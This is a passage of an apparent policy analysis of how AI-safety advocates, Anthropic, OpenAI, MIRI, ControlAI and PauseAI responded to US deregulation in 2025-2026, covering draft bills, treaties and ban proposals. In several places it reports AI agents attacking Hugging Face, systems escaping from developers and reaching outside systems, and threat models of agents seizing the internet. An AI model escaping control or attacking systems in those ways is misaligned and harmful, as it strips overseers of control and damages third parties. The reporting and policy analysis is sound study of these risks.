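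But elsewhere in the same series, Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with superintelligence could have robotic soldiers and police who always obey. An American president could have them too, which would remove one of the protections he counts on. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic adds to this worry. In a single national project, a researcher who objected to an order would have no rival American developer to join. Giving allies real powers over the project would help, but the United States has not offered them any.

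### How much time would a lead buy?

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the race strategies fail even if the United States wins. He wrote in *The Hopium Wars* that "the only winners will be machines" in a race between the United States and China. He believes people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He wants countries to set safety standards and develop AI tools that people can control.

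Hendrycks and colleagues expect a race to make officials careless as well. They recall that Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Officials who fear defeat by China might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI. The danger grows quickly if AI systems take over AI research. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of progress into one, and they think losing control would then be likely.

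Supporters of a race reply that a country can be careful only if it has a comfortable lead. They are right about the incentives, but how much a lead helps depends on how long the safety work takes. If the work takes six months, a two-year lead is plenty and a two-month lead is too short. If it takes five years, neither lead is enough, and the United States would need an agreement with its rivals before either side built superintelligence.

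## How did the authors of regulation-based plans respond?

Most who had proposed regulation kept asking for federal rules, but in 2025 they asked for less. Some put more effort into state laws, elections and companies' own policies. By late 2026, Anthropic was asking Congress for much more than it had wanted in 2024, and one group that had campaigned for licences no longer existed.

The federal turn only partly explains these changes. Anthropic has named politics as a reason for several of its decisions. In other cases, only the timing and content suggest a link, and a few of the changes had begun before Trump returned to office.

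### Disclosure in place of licences

OpenAI made the clearest retreat. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licences. In March 2025, in its proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan, the company asked for relief from state AI laws and offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal testers. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

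The timing suggests that OpenAI tailored its request to the new administration. But it also had a fast-growing business to protect from a licensing agency, which would have been a reason for the request under any president.

OpenAI moved part of the way back toward regulation in 2026. A framework it published that summer proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that OpenAI had listed obligations without stating the order they had to come in or what each depended on. For example, companies' safety reports are hard to compare until someone decides what they must contain. In September, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. This was still less than Altman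 requested in 2023, unless the rules would let an agency refuse permission.

Anthropic had less to give up, because in October 2024 it had asked mainly for published safety policies and a way to check them. When Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it too blunt in the New York Times and proposed a national transparency standard instead.

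A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gave two reasons for having stayed with disclosure so long. The first was that most policymakers would not consider anything beyond a hands-off approach, so transparency laws, chip controls and data on jobs "felt like all that was possible". The second was that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have given companies a lot of pointless work and missed the real risks.

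His first reason is explicitly about politics, but it covers the Biden years as well as Trump's. The second would have applied under any government. He was still calling transparency legislation "the right place to start" in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He asked for binding tests only after Anthropic's Mythos model showed how good AI had become at cyberattacks.

### State laws and the end of a Washington group

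Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and gave federal inaction as a reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company said it would have preferred a national law, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Anthropic later backed similar laws in New York and Illinois.

California's SB 53 does most of what Anthropic had wanted from Congress. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents within 15 days, with fines for violations. Those who had wanted licensing got much less of what they wanted.

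The advocacy group Encode was working on state legislation before the turn. It co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and then the weaker SB 53. The retreat from the first bill to the second therefore began with a Democratic governor's veto, while Biden was still president. Federal policy affected Encode's work later, when preemption threatened the state laws it had helped pass and it had to defend them.

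The Center for AI Policy, which had drafted a federal permit law and taken it to congressional offices, closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had complained that donors preferred research to advocacy. Raising money for a permit law was surely harder after January 2025, but this is an inference from the timing. The group had already turned to more modest proposals in July 2024.

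### Safety as national security

Some advocates of regulation tried to interest the new administration by stressing national security. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it wanted to base the federal safety debate partly on national security and economic competitiveness. Gladstone AI's founders proposed a licensing plan in 2024, then shifted in April 2025 to warning about Chinese spies.

The link to the turn is debatable in both cases, and mostly the emphasis changed. The State Department had paid for Gladstone's first plan, and the reporting requirement Biden introduced was already based on a defence statute.

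This approach suits tests of whether AI models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which CAISI has continued to run. It suits loss of control less well, because defence officials are used to asking what an enemy could do with a weapon rather than what the weapon might do by itself. The agent incidents of 2026 have probably made the second question easier to raise. The approach is also risky for companies that use it, because the government relied on national security powers for its two harshest measures against Anthropic.

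### Money for the midterms

Opponents of strict regulation organised first. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's frontier safety law. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, then set up Public First to support candidates who wanted stronger rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action. The group opposes overriding state AI laws unless Congress passes stronger protections, so the gift was a direct response to the federal campaign to override those laws.

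In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a report that Meta put $65 million into its own political effort but withdrew $25 million of it in the autumn. He also quotes a commentator who took this as a sign that opponents of regulation were spending far less than they had advertised. That may be true, but Meta's withdrawal is evidence about only one company. The Democrats' victory is also poor evidence that the safety committees succeeded, because a swing that large must have had many causes.

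Electing sympathetic legislators is a way to get a safety law passed, whatever the law contains, so this response did not replace anyone's original plan with a weaker one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 the company published version 3.0 without that promise.

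In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons.

- **Unclear evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either, and more capable models came out before such trials finished.
- **Politics.** The company cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that government action on safety had been slow.
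- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** It quoted a report from RAND, a research institute, that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

The three reasons depend on one another. Anthropic had hoped that its evidence that a model had reached a dangerous level would persuade governments to require the same safeguards of every developer. Without clear evidence or a willing government, a pause would bind only Anthropic. In that case, according to the policy as quoted in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026), "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

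Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he gave politics a smaller role, writing that the change came first and foremost from flaws in the old policy's design, not from a sudden realisation that regulation was unlikely, which he considered old news. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next important thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He thought most people would see a pause by one company as a false alarm.

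His account and the company's are compatible. Washington did not trigger the change, but the argument for it would have been much weaker if federal law had required the same safeguards of everyone. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic did not cause the revision. It came on the same day that the company published the new policy, and Karnofsky had already been pushing for the revision for about a year.

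Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, the month Trump took office, but he had begun spending much of his time advising the company in about autumn 2024. His move is therefore also weaker evidence than it might seem that he responded to the turn by giving up on Washington and choosing to work from inside a company.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic lists what it will do regardless of what its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets nonbinding public safety goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. The public gets more information than before, but the company's firm commitments no longer include the rule to stop when safeguards are missing. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible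 Scaling Policy* (2026).

Karnofsky denies that this is much of a loss. The company could always revise the policy, and the original advice to developers included an escape clause for when competitors rushed ahead. Supporters of these policies had also warned against relying on them. In 2023, Paul Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

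But Karnofsky also says he had hoped that company policies would be a floor for regulation if governments were willing to act, and might be the best available protection if they were not. The federal government turned out to be unwilling, and the protection from company policies then became weaker. His best reply is that a promise the company could not sensibly keep was never much protection. That may be right about safeguards against foreign states, but it is a less convincing reason to drop the general promise to stop.

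### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons, neither about federal policy. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

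He still thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant faults, and he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

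Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, including during training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

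Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The plan discusses federal policy mainly in terms of its speed. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards voluntarily "in parallel with the regulatory route". He was therefore proposing voluntary standards for the period before a law passes, not as a substitute for one.

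Altman promised the same access for evaluators. Lau and colleagues report that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay but did not make that promise. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown than one trying to catch up. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, but it does not show that the current pace is safe.

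Evaluators could answer part of Karpf's objection if they saw what employees see, but by the end of November they apparently did not. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that both companies had let evaluators in without giving them full access, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Daniel Kokotajlo and five others had already gone further in July, when they recommended taking perhaps a decade. Rapid progress in AI explains the recommendation at least as well as federal policy does. They also asked for much more than a transparency law, so the turn did not lead every author to ask for less.

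### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

Anthropic's requests to Congress grew between 2024 and late 2026, with one step back.

| Date | Main duties for large developers | Who could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Publish safety policies, with some way to check them | Nobody | A backstop if Congress was slow |
| June 2026 | Outside tests, security standards, incident reports | The government | Stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
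| October 2026 draft | Tests, regular outside evaluation, safety plans, incident reports | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| November 2026 | Risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period | The authorities, even during training and internal use | Free to go further in most areas |

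The major change was the June proposal, which would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts. Outsiders would test their models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release, with protections against political favouritism. Trump had signed his order on voluntary early access that month, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted him to make testing mandatory.

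Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill in October. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other federal agency could halt it.

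Safety advocates were angry, and Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the limits on blocking models and the limits on states were worst in combination. Commerce would have to show that nothing short of a halt would work, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer, while states might lose the power to suspend a model themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. He also noted that evaluators would not need a government licence, so they might compete for customers by offering the least bothersome audit. He liked the provisions that gave auditors continuing work and better access to information.

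Bores argued that, by Anthropic's own standard, the draft should not have overridden state law. In June, the company had written that Congress should not do so without a federal regime at least as strong as the one it proposed. Bores said the draft was weaker than that proposal and, in places, weaker than existing state laws.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was an early text for discussion. His answers, as Mowshowitz quotes them, were:

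- The company would rewrite the section on state laws, to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators.
- The power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it.
- The damage thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to look at them again.
- The draft did take account of the summer's incidents. A court could halt a model's internal use, and developers would have to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems.

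The last answer is fair, but it does not justify the rules on blocking. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in September that a more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in six to 12 months. Commerce probably could not have persuaded a judge that a danger so far off was imminent. Anthropic's draft would therefore have given officials little power to act early on the danger Amodei described.

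Bullock offered the most sympathetic explanation, that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the power to halt a model if they did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic had good grounds for such distrust after the Pentagon's retaliation and the June directive, though Cimino spoke only of abuse in general. On this reading, the draft was a response to arbitrary federal intervention, not to deregulation. Mowshowitz thought the company was simply protecting its business. Both motives would produce much the same text, so it is unclear from the draft which was stronger. But judicial review would give a company some protection against an unfair order even if the draft set a lower threshold and left state powers alone.

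### The November principles

Amodei (2026) corrected much of this on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for a federal law that mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and for keeping companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under his proposal, the authorities could stop the training or use of a model that lacked safeguards to match its abilities. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

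The October criticism and the election both help explain the change on state laws. Cimino had promised a revision before the election, but by the time Amodei published the essay, Democrats had won Congress and Lori Trahan had already changed the FRONTIER Act to floor preemption. Anthropic was then asking for roughly what the incoming majority seemed likely to support.

The newest idea is a legally required waiting period before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. During that period, staff can use the model for safety and security research if they have confirmed that it is safe.

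The difference in length matters. Suppose a developer produces four generations of models a year, one every 91 days, and can do no useful work on the next generation during the wait:

365 / (91 + 14) ≈ 3.5 generations a year

365 / (91 + 60) ≈ 2.4 generations a year

365 / (91 + 90) ≈ 2.0 generations a year

The legal wait could cut the pace by up to half, and Anthropic's own wait could cut it by about an eighth. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

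Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not ready. It had promised something close to this in 2023, but in February 2026 it argued against doing so alone. The delay is limited. The company continued smaller research projects and released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its security and alignment work is good enough for training to start.

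## What did advocates of a halt do next?

Halt advocates want governments to stop the development of superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe. The Biden administration had never supported a halt, so they did not lose an ally on that question when it left office in January 2025. Since then they have campaigned among the public and legislators, and in countries other than the United States. By late 2026 they had gathered tens of thousands of signatures on a public statement and won the support of about 125 British legislators for binding rules, and bills to ban superintelligence had been introduced in both Congress and the British Parliament. Neither bill was close to becoming law, and AI incidents drew politicians' attention at least as much as the campaigns did.

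### What they had asked Biden for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, focused mostly on technical research until mid-2023, when it began turning to policy and public communication. It wanted an international stop to work on AI smarter than people. ControlAI wanted a 20-year ban on superintelligence. PauseAI, a protest group founded in 2023, wanted a pause in frontier development. *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024) counted protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

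The Future of Life Institute had asked for a halt and also for mandatory rules that stopped short of one. Biden's reporting requirement was a small step towards those rules, but nothing he signed would have stopped a training run.

What halt advocates did lose was information about chips and training runs, when Trump's officials dropped the reporting duty and the diffusion rule.

The turn also does not explain why these groups began to look beyond the White House. MIRI had already changed course under Biden, and ControlAI started approaching British legislators in December 2024, after Trump's election but before he took office.

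### MIRI's four scenarios

In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) set out MIRI's view of where AI policy could go. It described four scenarios and rated the level of each major risk in each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop AI development, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
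| US National Project: the government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies keep developing AI with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold one another back by threatening to interfere | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements. The researchers regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, so a reader who expects alignment to be easier would rate the second and third scenarios as less dangerous.

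Trump's 2025 policy was closest to Light-Touch, though his officials often talked as if they were pursuing the national project. Barnett and Scher thought Light-Touch could not last, because governments would get more involved as AI became important to their armies and economies. Washington's interventions in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. Barnett and Scher were also pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, since some weapons, especially biological ones, seem easier to make than to defend against.

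Sabotage could keep development slow only if developers' security were good enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it.

Barnett and Scher addressed their paper partly to American national security officials. It distinguishes an Off Switch, the legal and technical machinery for stopping AI development, from a Halt, the decision to use it. Critics often conflate the two, but an official who thinks a halt would be a mistake today might still want the machinery for an emergency. The distinction is a sensible way to approach a government that wants to win the AI race, although a rival could reasonably suspect that anyone building the machinery means to use it.

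### The book and the draft treaty

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argued that superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. MIRI's theory is that public opinion has to change before policy does. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that leaders would find the political will if they and the public understood how extreme the risks were.

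Scher and colleagues' paper, published that November, contains MIRI's draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, because neither could usefully stop alone. The paper estimated that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

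The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is a hundredth of Biden's reporting threshold, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was trained with about four times that limit. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit.

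Since the members would not trust each other, most of the treaty is about checking:

1. Intelligence and police agencies find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.
2. Members track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. Owners move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.
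4. Inspectors there check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need constant physical access.
5. Officials interview researchers, and inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods.

The 16-chip limit makes sense when set against the thresholds. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second:

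10^22 / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^6 seconds, or 18 days

10^24 / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or 5 years

Someone with an unmonitored cluster could do a small training run in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level.

The treaty's most controversial provision would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, because a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. Probably thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to keep track of.

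An authoritarian government would like to have the power to track researchers and inspect computers. The paper responds that the present course is worse, because whoever controls an obedient superintelligence, perhaps ten people or fewer, might gain power that nobody could take away. That argument is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would see intrusive powers, possibly lasting decades, being used to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

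MIRI also acknowledges that under the treaty countries would go without useful AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Giving up that lead makes the treaty almost the opposite of the dominance agenda. Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for the treaty did not exist, so they also proposed a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

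### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI prioritized legislators over the executive. According to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), the group first makes parliamentarians aware of the problem, then builds a coalition, and only then presses for a prohibition. It does this mostly through private meetings, and it ends each one by asking for a public statement.

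*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) reports that by 5 May 2026, about three ControlAI staff in Britain had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Roughly half the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. The figures come from ControlAI, and the article discloses that its two writers belong to a volunteer community that works with the group.

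These legislators signed a statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They asked Britain to introduce "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but did not call for a halt. A signatory could be satisfied with a licensing law, so all 125 are willing to regulate but only some want a ban.

The article also claims that the campaign was among the fastest in recent British politics. It was quick for such an unfamiliar subject, but the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year. After sixteen months, ControlAI had 93 supporters in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so around 46 were MPs. However, ControlAI lacked the famous cause and well-connected backers that the People's Pledge had.

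Elsewhere the group has asked for more and has fewer supporters.

| Country | Reach | Request to legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 160 meetings, 125 signatories by May 2026 | Binding regulation, and later a ban |
| Canada | 100 legislators met in about nine months, more than 30 supporters by August 2026 | An international agreement to prohibit superintelligence |
| United States | 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months | Federal action on superintelligence |

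ControlAI's Canadian campaign has supporters among Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs and in the Senate, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the campaign led to parliamentary hearings, where people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute also testified. By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 legislators in four countries, including Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*.

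The theory's weak point is the step from legislators to ministers. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, British ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is unfair in one way, because ControlAI was mostly trying to see backbenchers, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). His government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

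### A statement that left and right could sign

*Keep the Future Human*, by the Future of Life Institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, depended on the American president. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement that did not depend on him. The statement, which Scher and colleagues quote in their paper, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

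Tens of thousands of people had signed the statement by the end of the year. An undated activist handout, *cheat sheet*, gives a total above 136,000, but it is a weak source. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses. People with such different politics could sign because the statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, how strict it would be or what should happen to present models. Any bill would have to settle those questions, which may shrink the coalition.

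Some of this breadth has carried over into politics. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders spoke in September 2026 at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). On the right, Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session of Congress on AI, against the wishes of her party's Speaker. Lau and colleagues report that Florida, under a Republican governor, tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. However, alarm is more common on the populist right than support for a permanent ban, and the lead sponsors of the American ban bill are both progressives.

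Polls show wide support for controlling AI but are weaker evidence of support for a halt. The institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults, released with the statement, found that about six in ten thought superhuman AI should not be made until it is proven safe or controllable. A respondent could agree with that and still oppose a treaty that shuts down research for decades. The handout also cites a 2025 Gallup finding that 97 per cent of Americans agree AI needs rules, which even a supporter of light regulation could accept. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll from November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The question did not separate fear of superintelligence from complaints about electricity bills.

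### PauseAI on the streets

PauseAI works through local chapters and lawful protest. It does not allow civil resistance, and people who wanted to go further formed a separate group, Stop AI. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. A former AI researcher also went on hunger strike at Google DeepMind in London. The strikers got press coverage but no response from either company.

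PauseAI's London chapter drew a few dozen people to a protest in summer 2025. Its march in February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, and one organiser counted 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI held the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. The organisers hoped to unite people who fear extinction with people who worry about jobs, art or democracy, two camps that have often distrusted each other. One protester wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI rather than a halt.

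Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that PauseAI UK brought out hundreds again after the summer's incidents. The marches are growing but still tiny by London's standards. In February, the protesters' direct demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the month before that he would advocate one if other companies and countries did the same, a condition that allows each of them to wait for the others.

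### Bills to stop or restrict development

| Measure | Introduced | Effect if passed |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment NC12 to a British cybersecurity bill | March 2026 | Ministers could order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US House | July 2026 | Developers must keep the ability to suspend or shut down advanced systems |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, Britain | September 2026 | Bans superintelligence and restricts its "precursors" |
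| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, US Congress | September 2026 | Bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development until federal rules exist |

The first two would let someone stop a system that has already gone wrong. Only the two September bills would prohibit building superintelligence.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the American ban on 23 September. The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to approve advanced systems before deployment. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could be forced to dissolve. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

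The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence before introducing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that this included some models already on sale. The definition in the press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds people across most domains or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

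ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by whether a system could seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. Officials cannot apply this definition or the American one with confidence until a system exists, by which time it may be too late. The sponsors therefore added controls that start earlier, on precursors in Britain and on all advanced development in the United States.

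MPs were due to debate Sobel's bill on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance of becoming law, because such bills rarely pass without government support. Ministers had also rejected the idea of a kill switch.

### What the incidents did

The timing helps separate the campaigns' effects from those of the 2026 incidents. The superintelligence statement, the February march, amendment NC12 and all 125 British signatures came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both ban bills and most of the alarm in Congress came after the disclosure.

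Sanders's office justified his bill by citing the systems that had escaped from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the rush of proposals that month to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic with a public warning. A policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians had never heard from a researcher before. ControlAI's American staff had met only 18 of the 535 members of Congress, according to its own figures, which is consistent with the adviser's account.

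The campaigns seem to have influenced what some politicians proposed once they were alarmed. Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* reports that ControlAI had a bill ready for Sobel and advised on the American one. Without that work, the incidents might have led only to kill switches and reporting rules. The campaigners probably don't deserve credit for OpenAI's pause in training or the Democrats' midterm victory, which both have more obvious causes.

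### Could anyone halt AI without the president?

Critics can object that none of this matters while the White House is opposed. A president negotiates treaties, signs or vetoes bills, and directs the agencies that would have to find the chips. Most leading AI developers are American. Trump called warnings of an AI takeover a "hoax" in September 2026, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*.

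The objection is correct about a complete and lasting halt, and halt advocates mostly accept it. MIRI's treaty has the United States as a founding member. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says that national laws cannot stop someone from building superintelligence elsewhere and that only agreements between countries can. The disagreement is about what to do until countries reach such agreements.

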